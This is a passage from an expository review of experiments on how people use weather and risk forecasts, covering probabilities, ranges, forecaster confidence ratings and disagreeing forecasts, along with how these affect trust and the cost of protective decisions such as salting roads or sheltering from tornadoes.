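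The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number (4.31, compared with 4.52 for the estimate alone) or in the report's writers (4.58, compared with 4.55). The vague sentence reduced trust in the number to 3.51 and in the writers to 4.19. A second experiment replicated the results for trust in the number, but the sentence no longer reduced trust in the writers.

Unemployment figures describe the present, and people might judge uncertainty about the future differently. They might excuse it because nobody knows the future, or they might trust predictions less to begin with. Kerr and colleagues tested this with 2,309 people in the UK, who read estimates of either current or future deaths from COVID-19. A numerical range had little effect on trustworthiness in either case. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range for the share of older patients needing hospital care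 made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but not its source. Vague statements of uncertainty could make both seem less trustworthy. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

These results suggest that forecasters are more likely to lose trust with a vague statement such as "the low could be somewhat higher or lower" than with a numerical one such as "a 20% chance of freezing." Numbers increased trust in the weather experiments, but these results do not show the same effect. One possible reason is that the weather forecasts gave the chance of the exact event people had to decide about, whereas a range around an unemployment figure did not help anyone make a decision. The students also saw many forecasts turn out wrong, so they had more opportunities to value a forecast that had allowed for error.

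People may trust a number given with a range but not use the range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. A road manager who paid as little attention to the width of a forecast's range would sometimes fail to salt the roads when they needed it and sometimes salt them unnecessarily, while trusting the forecast equally in both cases.

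### Trusted advice that costs more

Adding a probability raised both trust and decision quality in Joslyn and LeClerc's salting game, the false-alarm experiment and the 2023 snow experiment. In Grounds's online version of the salting game, adding one raised trust without significantly improving the expected value of decisions. Advice can affect trust and decision quality very differently, as the next table shows. It uses the nightly counts from the false-alarm experiment and averages trust over students with and without a probability.

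| Computer advised salt from | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Nights when the advice matched the weather | Average trust | Expected cost per night of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 37% | 2.33 | $963 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 48% | 2.63 | $920 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 60% | 2.74 | $963 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 68% | 2.76 | $1,138 |

Students trusted advice more when it was right on a larger share of nights. But failing to salt before a freeze cost five times as much as salting unnecessarily, so the advice that was right most often was also the most expensive to follow. LeClerc suggests that wishful thinking may have led students to trust advice with fewer false alarms. A simpler explanation is that they judged the advice by how often it was right and gave too little weight to the cost of each mistake.

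The students who received the 40% advice avoided much of the extra cost because they made the choice it recommended no more often than students without advice would have. Yet they trusted it as much as any other advice in the experiment. A road agency that chose its warning policy by surveying drivers' trust could easily pick this one, and would bear the extra cost if its managers followed the advice.

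Students in the experiment gave higher trust ratings on nights when they followed the advice (3.02) than on nights when they did not (2.59). This does not show that trust made them follow it, because a student who had already decided to salt would probably trust the computer more if it agreed.

Trust can also fall while decisions improve. In Su and colleagues' study, students trusted two forecasters less when they disagreed, but closed schools more often, 63% of the time instead of 57%. In the trials analyzed, heavy snow followed half of the forecasts whether or not the forecasters agreed, so closing was always the better choice. Students finished the game with an average of 72.3 points, and could have had 72 by ignoring the forecasts and closing every school.

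## What do people do when the forecast itself is in doubt?

When the mean forecast is 34°F and the SD is 2°F, the chance of freezing is 16% if the model behind the forecast is sound. The SD shows how much the temperature could vary according to the model, but not the chance that the model is wrong, perhaps because nobody has measured temperatures in the valley it covers. Forecasters often suspect such problems but can't put a number on them, so some add a verbal rating, such as "low confidence." The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the evidence for its findings in a similar way.

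A forecaster's confidence in a forecast is separate from the forecast's spread. A person can be certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, yet have little confidence in a 1% chance of frost that came from a faulty thermometer. People can use a confidence rating to decide how far to rely on a probability, but not to work out what probability to use instead.

### Blankets for a place nobody has forecast before

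Padilla and colleagues tested how ratings of forecaster confidence affect decisions in their alpaca task, where the threshold for acting was a 17% chance of freezing. In the first experiment, 90 people each made 48 decisions from quantile dotplots with twenty dots. The first 12 forecasts had no rating. The other 36 showed the same 12 dotplots three times, once each with high, medium and low forecaster confidence. As an example of low confidence, the instructions described a forecast for a remote part of Peru that the scientists had never forecast before. Participants did not learn how any night turned out.

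Every forecast had a standard deviation of 2°F, so the best point to stop sending blankets was a mean of 33.9°F. When forecasts had no confidence rating, participants stopped below that point, which was too risky, and when confidence was rated low, they stopped above it, which was too cautious. With medium or high confidence, they stopped somewhere between those two temperatures.

People were more cautious when a forecast was rated high confidence than when it had no rating, which is odd, since a high rating gave them no reason to doubt the forecast. Mentioning confidence may have reminded them that forecasts can be wrong. But the forecasts without a rating always came first, so practice could also explain the difference. The comparison between high and low confidence doesn't have this problem.

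People differed widely in how much a low confidence rating changed their choices. For 46 of the 90, it raised the crossover temperature by no more than 1°F compared with no rating. It raised the crossover by 1 to 2°F for another 19 and by more than 2°F for 17, while the other eight moved the opposite way or had extreme crossovers. Many of the 46 barely changed, but a full degree matters with these forecasts, because someone whose crossover rises from 33 to 34°F goes from acting at a 31% chance of freezing to acting at 16%. The 17 most responsive people raised theirs by an average of 2.25°F between medium and low confidence alone. Someone who started at the optimum and moved up that far would send blankets at a 2% chance of freezing.

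In the second experiment, another 90 people made 144 decisions each, with forecasts of three different widths.

| Experiment | SD of the forecast | Optimal crossover | Ratings that made people more cautious than no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2°F | 33.9°F | High, medium and low |
| 2 | 1°F | 33.0°F | Low |
| 2 | 2°F | 33.9°F | Low |
| 2 | 3°F | 34.9°F | High, medium and low |

Participants sent blankets at higher mean temperatures when the forecast was wider, as they should have. The confidence rating affected their choices less than the width did, and less than it had affected choices in the first experiment. With the two narrower forecasts, 41% of participants took more risk when confidence was rated low than when there was no rating, compared with 32% with the widest forecasts. If the rating had no effect and people's answers just varied, about half would have taken more risk and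 half less, so the average increase in caution came from a modest majority.

In both experiments, people also trusted forecasts less as the forecaster's confidence rating fell, but the width of the forecast made almost no difference to trust. This may be because people care more about a forecast's quality than its width. It may also be because the rating was given in words and the width was shown in a picture, a confound that Padilla and colleagues acknowledge.

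Some researchers recommend that forecasters state their confidence whenever possible, partly because confidence ratings made people less inclined to take risks. That effect would not help people who already take precautions too readily.

### Power shutoffs under a doubtful forecast

In Fygenson and colleagues' wind task, low confidence did not simply make people more cautious. The researchers analyzed data from 296, 314 and 312 people in three experiments, a total of 922, although the paper gives 923. Participants saw a chart of the wind speed with a 50% band for the next hour, and decided whether to shut off a circuit in case the wind crossed 50 mph. In the first experiment, some charts had a line of text rating the forecasters' confidence as high or low, and others had no rating.

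With this task's payoffs, shutting off the power was the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. The next table compares the odds of shutting off the power. A figure of 1.8 means the odds were 1.8 times as high with a low-confidence rating as with no rating.

| Chance of dangerous wind | Better choice | Effect of low confidence on the odds of a shutoff | Average cost of the wrong choice |
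|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave on | 1.3 times (could be chance) | 6 cents |
| 25% | Leave on | 1.8 times | 2 cents |
| 50% | Shut off | 0.7 times | 3 cents |
| 75% | Shut off | 0.6 times | 8 cents |
| 95% | Shut off | 0.9 times (could be chance) | 12 cents |

When told that forecasters had low confidence, people shut off the power more often at a 25% chance and less often at 50% and 75%. Someone who would otherwise shut it off on 30% of the charts at a 25% chance would do so on about 44%, and someone who would otherwise do so on 85% of the charts at a 75% chance would do so on about 77%. High confidence changed little, except that it made shutoffs more common at 95%. People seem to assume that forecasters are confident unless told otherwise.

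All three changes were in the wrong direction, because the stated chances in this game were correct. The researchers made the wind cross 50 mph as often as the chart indicated, whatever the rating. Participants would have lost nothing by ignoring the ratings, but they had no way to know that.

### Why the two patterns may be compatible

In the 2021 study, doubt made people more cautious, while in the 2026 study it made them more cautious when the chance of harm was low and less cautious when it was high. The choice of forecasts may explain part of the difference. In the first alpaca experiment, the chance of freezing ranged from less than 1% to about 60%, and only two of the twelve dotplots showed a chance of 50% or more. If doubt makes every chance feel closer to 50%, it would have made the other ten nights seem more dangerous. It would also make a 25% chance of high wind seem higher and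 a 75% chance seem lower.

The method of analysis also affects what a study can detect. Padilla and colleagues' main statistical model gave each person an S-shaped curve with the same steepness for every rating, so it could detect a shift toward caution or risk but not a flattening of the curve. Fygenson and colleagues estimated the effect of the rating separately at each chance of high wind, which let them find opposite effects at 25% and 75%. Some flattening may have occurred in the alpaca task too, since choices there varied more when confidence was low.

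Low confidence also reduced shutoffs when the forecast was 50%, which a pull toward 50% would not explain. Fygenson and colleagues suggest that low confidence left people less sure which action to take given the forecast. If people choose less consistently, a common choice becomes less common, whether or not it was the right one. Testing the alpaca task with freezing chances of 75% and 90% would show whether the two studies disagree.

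### Symbols, colors and fog

In the other two experiments, Fygenson and colleagues compared text with symbols below the chart and with changes to the band. They showed high, medium or low confidence through blur, transparency or traffic-light colors. Low confidence again tended to raise shutoffs at a 25% chance and lower them at 50% and 75%. Medium confidence did not differ consistently from high, so including a medium level added little.

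Most of the designs affected decisions much as text did, but transparent symbols and a band with a foggy gray outline led to more caution when confidence was low and the chance of high wind was 5% or 25%. The researchers had used fog because blurring the band would have made it look wider, and people tend to act when a band reaches the critical line. But the fog grew darker as confidence fell, and participants associated it with danger more strongly than they associated the blurred symbols with danger. They also associated the traffic-light colors more with danger than with uncertainty, although those colors affected decisions about as much as text did.

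These differences came from exploratory comparisons. When the researchers tested whether the design changed how people combined the rating with the chance of high wind, a simpler model without that effect fitted better. Designers therefore have some reason to avoid dark fog, but little reason to prefer color to a plain sentence.

### When several forecasts disagree

People may also doubt a forecast because forecasters disagree. If one weather app gives a 60% chance of rain and two others give 30% and 25%, each forecast is precise, but the user still doesn't know which to believe.

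*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) studied this with a version of the alpaca task in which the penalty was $5,000 and the threshold 20%. Participants first made 18 decisions, each from a single forecast drawn as a cumulative curve whose height at 32°F gives the chance of freezing. They then made 12 decisions from the forecasts of seven agencies, all described as reliable. In the first experiment, 80 people saw all seven curves and 76 saw only a p-box, the shaded region between the two outermost curves.

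The researchers estimated that, with either display, people gave about three-quarters of the weight to the most alarming forecast and the rest to the least alarming. If the forecasts ranged from a 10% to a 34% chance of freezing, the average participant would have acted as if the chance were about 28%, above the midpoint of 22%.

The same people waited for too high a chance before acting, which partly cancels this apparent caution. With single forecasts, the average participant started sending blankets at a 31% chance of freezing, when the right threshold was 20%. In the example, the average participant would read the forecasts as 28% and not send blankets, while a person who took the midpoint, 22%, and applied the right threshold would send them. At least 23 people said they had been cautious for the sake of the alpacas. One of them described sending blankets at about 40%, twice the right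 threshold, as "the most conservative and safe choice".

In a second experiment, 142 people saw twenty forecast curves, nineteen close together and one apart from the rest. People ignored the outlying forecast when it was reassuring but only discounted it when it was alarming. The estimates imply that on average they gave the alarming forecast about a quarter of the weight, although it was only one of twenty. People also varied more when the outlier was alarming. About 39% seem to have disregarded it, while 31% relied more on it than on the other nineteen.

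A p-box would have hidden this clustering, since it shows only the outer edges. That keeps readers from treating nineteen similar forecasts, which may come from closely related models, as nineteen independent pieces of evidence, but it also keeps them from noticing that an extreme forecast stands alone. Sarma and colleagues suggest p-boxes for designers who don't want the clustering to influence decisions.

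### How many forecasts do people want?

In their study of forecast order, Matzen and colleagues let 192 people choose how many differing forecasts to see. Each trial of the power-shutoff task began with one wind forecast, and participants could add up to 19 more, one at a time. When extra forecasts were free, people typically looked at five or six before deciding, and at more when the chance of high wind was 25% or 50% than when the answer was obvious. The order of the forecasts did not affect their decisions.

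When each extra forecast cost one cent, people bought far fewer, and many decided from the first one alone. Those who saw the lowest wind forecast first shut off the power less often, and their decisions got worse. For one cent, they could also have seen the highest forecast, and so the full range. A correct choice earned 10 cents, and an unsafe one could cost 25. In this group, people who rarely bought a second forecast left the circuit on in 69% of the trials where the wind became dangerous, compared with 34% for the others. Their average bonus was minus 15 cents, while the others averaged 81 cents. The people who bought least may also have been the least careful, so the missing forecasts may not explain the whole gap.

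Few participants realized that the order was fixed. Of the 144 who saw an extreme or average forecast first, 19 described the pattern correctly. A manager who checks one app each morning could also fail to notice that the first forecast they see always leans one way.

Earlier research summarized by Matzen and colleagues found that trust rises as a chart shows more forecasts, up to about six to nine, and that including extreme forecasts can lower it. *Striking a Balance* (2024) examined whether a designer could combine a larger set into something easier to read. Its two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, used 24 to 44 real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, without naming the disease. Some people saw every forecast as a line, others saw a single summary band, and the rest saw designs in between. They predicted the number of deaths four weeks later, gave a range, and rated how much the actual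 figure surprised them.

The best design grouped the forecasts into eight clusters and drew one line from each, so a forecast unlike all the others still appeared. Compared with a chart of every forecast, it brought people's predictions 10 to 15 pixels closer to the outcome, on a chart several hundred pixels high, and lowered their surprise by about 9 points out of 100. The smaller of the two improvements in accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). People trusted this design about as much as the chart of every forecast.

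People's trust in a chart was a poor guide to how well they predicted with it. In the first experiment of *Striking a Balance*, people on average trusted violin plots most, which show the distribution at each date as a symmetrical shape. But those who used them gave ranges that missed the outcome more often, and the outcome surprised them more. People who used another design, which joined clusters of forecasts from week to week, gave ranges that captured the outcome more often, partly because the ranges were wider. People rated this design less trustworthy than a chart showing the full set of forecast lines. Nobody in these experiments had to pay for protection, so the results show how well people predicted but not whether they would have acted at the right time.

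### What should a rational person do?

The threshold rule compares a probability with the cost-loss ratio. Calling a forecast "low confidence" makes people trust its probability less but doesn't give them another to use, so they can't apply the rule. Fygenson and colleagues say that how much people should adjust for low confidence is an unanswered question. The answer depends on which part of the forecast the forecaster doubts.

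Suppose the forecaster doubts that the forecast carries much information. A sensible reader would then move partway from the stated chance p toward the usual chance b for that place and season:

q = w × p + (1 − w) × b,

where w is the weight the forecast deserves. Take a stated 10% chance of freezing that deserves half the weight. If a third of nights there freeze at that time of year, q is about 22%, and the aid worker with a 17% threshold should send blankets. If only 4% of nights freeze, q is 7% and the blankets can stay in the warehouse. In that milder place, even a stated 25% chance becomes 14.5%, so low confidence would be a reason to do less.

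The forecaster may instead believe that the central temperature is about right but the spread is too narrow. With a mean of 34.5°F, widening the SD from 2 to 3°F raises the chance of freezing from 11% to 20%, which justifies using blankets. This reading supports the caution many participants showed in 2021. The instructions mentioned missing information about a remote area, which fits either reading, so the experiment can't show whether participants responded by the right amount.

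Neither reading easily justifies the 2026 pattern. Doubling the spread would raise a 25% chance of high wind to about 37%, just over the 35% threshold for a shutoff, but it would leave 50% unchanged and lower 75% only to 63%. Moving toward a usual chance doesn't work for a single person either, because the usual chance would have to be above 35% to lift a 25% forecast over the threshold and below 35% to bring a 50% forecast under it. But the averages don't prove that anyone was this inconsistent. If everyone moved most of the way toward 40%, a person who acts at 30% would become more cautious about the 25% forecast, and a person who waits for 45% would become less cautious about the 50% one.

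Some theorists think such doubt shouldn't be reduced to a single probability. Sarma and colleagues describe an argument by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about three bets, each with an expected 50% chance of winning but with evidence of different quality. Gärdenfors and Sahlin argue that people would accept the bet with reliable evidence and refuse the other two. A road manager can't refuse to bet, since leaving the road unsalted is also a choice. But salting costs the same whatever the true chance of ice, so a manager who dislikes unreliable probabilities has a reason to salt.

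This debate has led to several rules for acting when forecasts disagree. The principle of indifference gives every forecast equal weight, so the decision maker can average them and apply the usual threshold. Critics object that having no reason to favor one forecast is different from knowing that all are equally likely to be right, and that the result depends on how many forecasts are available. The maximin rule judges each action by the forecast that makes it look worst. With a 20% threshold and forecasts of 5%, 10% and 30%, the average is 15%, so an aid worker who averages keeps the blankets, while one who follows maximin uses the 30% forecast and sends them. The optimism-pessimism rule uses a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Sarma and colleagues used it to measure their participants' choices without claiming that any particular weight was correct.

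Maximin also applies to a single doubtful forecast if the reader treats it as a range. At Fygenson and colleagues' payoffs, it favors a shutoff at a stated 25% chance once the range extends at least from 5% to 45%. If the range reaches 50%, it always favors a shutoff. Under this rule, doubt about a single forecast, like a wider spread, could therefore justify more shutoffs at 25%, but never fewer at 50% or 75%.

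Forecasters who have records can do some of this work for readers. If freezing followed 20% of past low-confidence forecasts that gave a 10% chance, they can publish 20%. They would need to tell readers about the correction so that readers don't adjust the figure again. Padilla and colleagues warn that including expert doubt in a single figure makes a forecast less transparent, which may reduce trust. For a new area with no records, a reason such as "we have no instruments in this valley" would help more than "low confidence" alone, because it gives readers some idea of what could be wrong.

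Low confidence may also be a reason to wait for a better forecast, if the decision can wait. At a 17% chance of freezing, the aid worker's expected cost is about $1,000 with or without blankets. A perfect forecast that arrived in time would cut this to about $170, because the worker would buy blankets only on the one night in six when the temperature fell to freezing. Even a modestly better forecast could save far more than it costs to phone a second forecaster.

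## Do the results hold for other people and more urgent situations?

Most participants in these experiments were university students or people who do small tasks online for money. They had time to think, and a bad decision usually cost them a few cents. Public forecasts also reach people who find percentages difficult and people who have only minutes to get to a shelter.

### People who find numbers difficult

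Grounds ran three versions of the road-salting game to find out who benefits from probabilities. The penalty was $6,000 and the action threshold was 17%, as in Joslyn and LeClerc's game. The first version was the online game with a flat payment. The second had 339 students and the third had 695 Mechanical Turk workers, after exclusions, and both paid a bonus based on the final balance. The table shows the expected cost per night of people's choices.

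| Forecast | Study 1 (online, flat payment) | Study 2 (students, bonus) | Study 3 (online, bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | $1,071 | $1,100 | $1,053 |
| With advice | $1,044 | $1,096 | $1,032 |
| With probability | $1,048 | $1,051 | $1,020 |
| With both | Not tested | $1,021 | $1,012 |

Adding a probability to the single temperature significantly improved decisions in the second and third studies but not in the first. Grounds attributes this difference to the flat payment, but payment may have mattered less than that suggests. The probability saved $23 a night in the first study and $32 in the third, a modest difference, and the third study could detect a smaller benefit because it had about twice as many people per format.

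These studies also compared a probability alone with a probability plus advice, which Joslyn and LeClerc's experiments did not. Adding the advice saved another $30 a night among the students and $8 in the third study, but Grounds does not report either saving as significant. The advice had a clearer effect on nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, when people most often fail to salt. With advice, the students left the road unsalted on 50% of these nights instead of 64%, and people in the third study did so on 57% instead of 68%.

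Participants also took a numeracy test with seven questions about chance. The next table shows how much lower the expected nightly cost was for each additional correct answer.

| Forecast | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | $24 | $1 | $8 |
| With advice | $21 | $17 | $7 |
| With probability | $24 | $16 | $7 |
| With both | Not tested | $10 | $14 |

Numeracy also helped people who saw no percentages, so its benefit does not seem to come only from understanding percentages. In the first and third studies, it helped people who saw a single temperature about as much as those who saw percentages. Among the students, it made no difference for those who saw a single temperature, but it helped those who received advice without a percentage.

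Grounds suggests that numerate people may either be better at judging the chance of ice from a temperature or see more clearly why a $6,000 penalty justifies paying for salt when ice is unlikely. The first explanation can't account for the results with percentages, because those forecasts gave the chance. In the third study, numerate people who saw a percentage were less likely to leave the road unsalted at a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, which suggests that they had a better strategy. But Grounds did not ask how likely they thought freezing was. Unlike Qin's experiments, the study therefore can't separate people's estimates of the chance from how high they thought it had to be to justify salting.

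Effort may also explain part of the relationship, because careless participants would do badly on both the numeracy test and the game. The first study gave people the least reason to be careful, and the benefit of each correct answer on the numeracy test was about three times as large there as in the third study for the formats they shared.

About a third of participants answered no more than two of the seven numeracy questions correctly. For them, the format of the forecast made no significant difference in any of the studies. Grounds concludes that probabilities do not harm people with low numeracy but do not help them as they help others. The evidence that probabilities do no harm is stronger than the evidence that they help this group less. In the third study, low scorers had an expected cost of $1,035 with a probability and $1,070 with a single temperature, a saving of $35, compared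 with $32 for the whole sample. The low scorers' saving narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but their group was only about a third the size of the whole sample.

People with little formal education seem to have gained even more. In the third study, those with a high school diploma or less had an expected cost of $1,115 with a single temperature, $1,034 with a probability and $1,019 with advice. This group had only 59 people, about 15 per format, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) also concluded in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* that people can benefit from intervals without an advanced education or a full understanding of probability. When the researchers removed the drawings and gave the interval only in words, participants stopped mistaking its two ends for a daytime high and an overnight low.

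Other traits mattered less than numeracy. Among the students, working memory, skill at visual puzzles and willingness to take financial risks did not predict the quality of decisions. Working memory did predict it before Grounds excluded 80 students who had made too many mistakes in the part of the memory test that asked whether sentences made sense. Those students may not have been trying. People who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer salted more often when they saw a probability, whether or not they should have.

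The results for age, education and income varied between studies. More educated people made worse decisions in the first study but better ones in the third. In the third study, people with higher incomes did worse than those with lower incomes when the forecast included advice, perhaps because they were less inclined to follow the advice. None of the abilities or characteristics that Grounds measured predicted trust in the forecast. Only 3% to 4% of the online participants were 60 or older, so the results may not apply to elderly people.

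### Experts and ice

Training might help people more than general skill with numbers does. *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing 79 academics and forecasters with 59 members of the public and people who use forecasts at work. Participants imagined shipping vegetables across a strait that often freezes. A small ship cost £1,000 and could break through ice up to 1 meter thick, while a large one cost £5,000 and could break through up to 5 meters. If they chose the small ship and the ice was too thick for it, the spoiled vegetables cost another £8,000. No real money was at stake, and participants did not learn how thick the ice turned out to be.

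Each participant saw forecasts of a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of ice thicker than 1 meter, in four formats. One was a sentence stating the probability. Another was a spaghetti plot, which showed ten possible forecasts as separate lines. The other two, a fan plot with shaded bands and a series of box plots, summarized the same ten lines. None of the plots marked the middle of the forecast.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
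|---|---|---|
| Choices scored as correct, out of 3 | 1.81 | 1.67 |
| Best guess of ice thickness | 1.06 m | 1.24 m |
| Difference between the highest and lowest thickness expected | 1.84 m | 1.57 m |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the scoring of the choices seems to contain a mistake. Mulder and colleagues state that the large ship became the better choice above a 56% chance of thick ice. If p is the chance of thick ice, the small ship's expected cost is £1,000 + p × £8,000, which equals the large ship's £5,000 when p is 50%. Dividing £5,000 by £9,000 gives 56%, but that calculation leaves out the £1,000 cost of the small ship when it gets through.

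With the correct threshold, the two ships have the same expected cost at a 50% chance, so neither choice is wrong, but the researchers counted the large ship as an error. Someone who chose the small ship at 30% and the large one at 50% and 70% would have scored 2 out of 3 without making a mistake. The experts' lead of 0.14 could come entirely from this question. Both groups scored only a little above the 1.5 expected from flipping a coin. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts choose better.

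Experts expected thinner ice on average than non-experts did, but allowed for a wider range of outcomes. This is stronger evidence that experts interpret forecasts differently, since these answers did not depend on the threshold. The format also affected the range people inferred, which was widest with the spaghetti plot, narrower with the box plot and narrowest with the fan plot, even though the box and fan plots showed the same percentiles. The format had no significant effect on which ship people chose.

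The experts in this study were mostly people who made forecasts or studied the atmosphere. The 20 people who made weather-related decisions at work counted as non-experts, so the comparison does not show how professional decision makers differ from the public. Matzen and colleagues' study comes closer to that comparison, and its grid operators relied on the same visual cues as other participants.

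### Forecasts of influenza

In a 2023 experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar gap between understanding and choice with influenza forecasts. They used the kinds of forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects each week, such as when the season will begin and how severe it will be. The 301 Mechanical Turk workers in the analysis each saw one type of display and advised four hypothetical friends. These friends were deciding when to send vaccination reminders, how many patients to move out of a hospital, when to keep a vulnerable child home from daycare, and whether to travel.

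For each decision, participants also had to read a value from the display and say what range it fell in. The display affected how well they did this, but had no significant effect on their advice or confidence.

| Display | Average comprehension score, out of 8 | Share who advised taking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 6.0 | 30% |
| Tree map (rectangles sized by probability) | 5.5 | 33% |
| Density plot | 5.3 | 30% |
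| 90% interval | 4.6 | 36% |

The researchers had expected bar charts and tree maps to work best for choices between categories, and density plots and intervals to work best for choices about amounts. Matching the display to the decision made no difference. Bar charts did best throughout, probably because people were most familiar with them.

Confidence was almost unrelated to comprehension. People who considered themselves familiar with their display were more confident but understood it less well. People who reported a medical background scored about 1.7 points lower than others, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. The researchers suggest that familiarity made people overconfident and careless. Some participants may also have exaggerated their experience and hurried through the task. A third of the sample reported a medical background, and they tended to finish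 sooner. Removing the 20 people who failed every attention check did not change the results, but it would not have removed everyone who rushed.

This experiment provides little evidence on whether probabilities improve health decisions. Every participant saw a display of uncertainty, so no comparison group saw a single number. The scenarios also did not set a cost and a loss for each decision, so there was no threshold for judging the advice.

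### Seven updates on a tornado

A tornado forecast can change several times in an hour. The US National Weather Service gives the public two main levels of alert. A watch means that tornadoes are possible in the area, and a warning means that one is imminent or already occurring and people should shelter. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues compared these alerts with probabilities to see whether numbers still help when the forecast keeps changing.

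In their game, 489 students followed 40 storms, each with seven updates. After each update, they could take shelter, decide not to, or wait. They lost 303 points if they sheltered at the first update and 447 if they sheltered at the last. They lost nothing for waiting at the first three updates, then 20 points each time after that. If a tornado struck while they were outside the shelter, they lost 1,500 points. The best choice was to shelter if the chance of a strike was 25% or more, to wait if it was between 13% and 24%, and to decide against sheltering if it was lower.

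Some students saw watches and warnings, and others saw an exact percentage, a range such as 13–24%, a color, or a color with a range. Every format except the exact percentage changed where the best choice changed, so a student who sheltered only when a warning appeared would have made the best choice every time.

| Forecast | Overestimate of a 25–40% chance, in percentage points | Storms in which students sheltered | Average shortfall from the best choice, in points |
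|---|---|---|---|
| Watch or warning | 34 | 37% | 6.65 |
| Color | 42 | 36% | 5.75 |
| Percentage | 18 | 26% | 4.10 |

Students who saw percentages judged the chance of a tornado more accurately and made significantly better decisions than those who saw watches and warnings. A range worked nearly as well as an exact percentage. The improvement in decisions was small compared with a penalty of 1,500 points. Students who saw percentages decided about a third of an update too late, while those who saw watches and warnings decided too early by about the same amount.

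Even students who saw the exact percentage seemed to overestimate it. They answered by marking an unnumbered line that ran from "impossible" to "certain", so a student could know the chance was 30% and still mark the middle because 30% felt high for a tornado. The difference between formats is therefore more informative than the size of the overestimate.

Colors also led people to confuse how likely a tornado was with how severe it would be. According to the instructions, every storm would bring similar winds, so ratings of the likely damage should have stayed the same. But they varied, and they varied most among students who saw colors, perhaps because weather maps often use color for wind speed or rainfall.

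Trust was significantly higher with a percentage than with a color, averaging 50 versus 43 out of 100. Trust did not differ significantly between percentages and the usual watches and warnings.

Whether sheltering less often was an improvement depends on the stakes. In the game, the loss from a tornado was about five times the loss from going to the shelter at the first update. If it had been fifty times as large, sheltering at once would have been worthwhile at a 2% chance of a tornado, and students who saw watches and warnings would often have been right to be more cautious. People who might be killed have good reason to use a threshold that low.

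The same difficulty appeared in earlier experiments with map-based tornado warnings. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* compared a plain outline of the warned area with five formats that added probabilities. The probabilities improved understanding and trust. But when the outline marked a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions at low probabilities, although they made more at high ones. One of the experiments had an action threshold of 9%, so people who saw only the plain outline could decide well by sheltering whenever they were inside it, while a stated 10% gives people a reason to stay where they are.

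Gulacsik and colleagues' game also made the task more complicated but not more urgent. The students apparently worked at their own pace, and most students at their university have no experience of tornadoes. In Cheong and colleagues' wildfire experiment, time pressure reversed the advantage of numbers over maps, so percentages may not help someone who has thirty seconds to decide.

### Real warnings

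Many people do not act on the warnings they already receive. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a study by Nagele and Trainor in which people under a tornado warning were no more likely to shelter than people elsewhere in the same county. Grounds puts the share who sheltered at about 40%. Mandatory evacuation orders have also had mixed success. Grounds reports that 42% of residents interviewed after Hurricanes Andrew and Hugo had left their homes, and that about 60% left for Hurricane Ike.

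These figures show room for improvement, but not whether stating a percentage would help, because none of them compares warnings with and without a probability. Some people also stay behind because they have no car, nowhere to go or a pet they will not leave, and a clearer forecast would not solve those problems.

Since April 2006, official US tornado watches have included the chance of two or more tornadoes and the chance of at least one strong one. Dunham, Krocak and Prestley report in *Tornado Watch Probabilities in Practice* that emergency managers now consider probabilistic information very important to their work. This evidence comes from practice, but emergency managers are professionals, so it may not apply to lay people, and it doesn't show that the probabilities improve decisions. More recently, Fields (2025) randomly assigned 347 people to traditional or probabilistic tornado warnings,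 but the exposures were again simulated.

None of the studies described above was a field test that sent warnings with and without a percentage to people in similar danger and then found out who took shelter. The case for putting percentages in public warnings therefore still rests on simulations, and not all of them found that percentages made people more likely to protect themselves. In the study by Gulacsik and colleagues, students sheltered in 26% of storms when given percentages and 37% when not. A similar drop during a real tornado could lead to deaths.

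## How much do the measured differences mean?

Two formats can differ clearly in how many risky decisions people make with them and hardly at all in what those decisions cost. A wrong choice is cheap when the chance of freezing is near the action threshold. For the road company, salt costs $1,000 and the penalty is $3,000. At a 30% chance of freezing, leaving the road unsalted has an expected cost of $900, so a manager who salts wastes $100. At a 36% chance, the expected cost is $1,080, so a manager who does not salt loses $80. In general, the wrong choice costs

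|p × L − C| = L × |p − C/L|,

which here is $30 for each percentage point between the chance of freezing and the threshold.

Stokes and colleagues paid a bonus of five cents per $1,000, so salting at a 30% chance of freezing cost a participant an expected 0.5 cents, and not salting at 36% cost 0.4 cents. Not salting at 90% would have cost 8.5 cents. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) describes the general pattern, calling such optima "inevitably quite flat," meaning that people can depart somewhat from the best rule and lose almost nothing.

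### Four ways to score a decision

A count of "rational" decisions doesn't show these differences. Suppose two managers each choose correctly on ten nights out of twelve. One salts at a 30% chance of freezing and fails to salt at 36%, for a total expected loss of $180. The other salts at 5% and fails to salt at 90%, for an expected loss of $2,550. Both have the same count, and both made one cautious mistake and one risky one, but the second manager's expected loss is about 14 times as large.

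We can also translate crossover temperatures into money. In the first experiment by Stokes and colleagues, people who heard the plain recording switched about half a degree below the best temperature. The forecast means ran from about 30 to 34.2°F. If they were evenly spread, a person who always switched at that point would make a mistake on one or two of the twelve nights and lose about $440 in total, or about two cents of bonus. The dotplot group's crossover was so close to the best temperature that it would have cost almost nothing.

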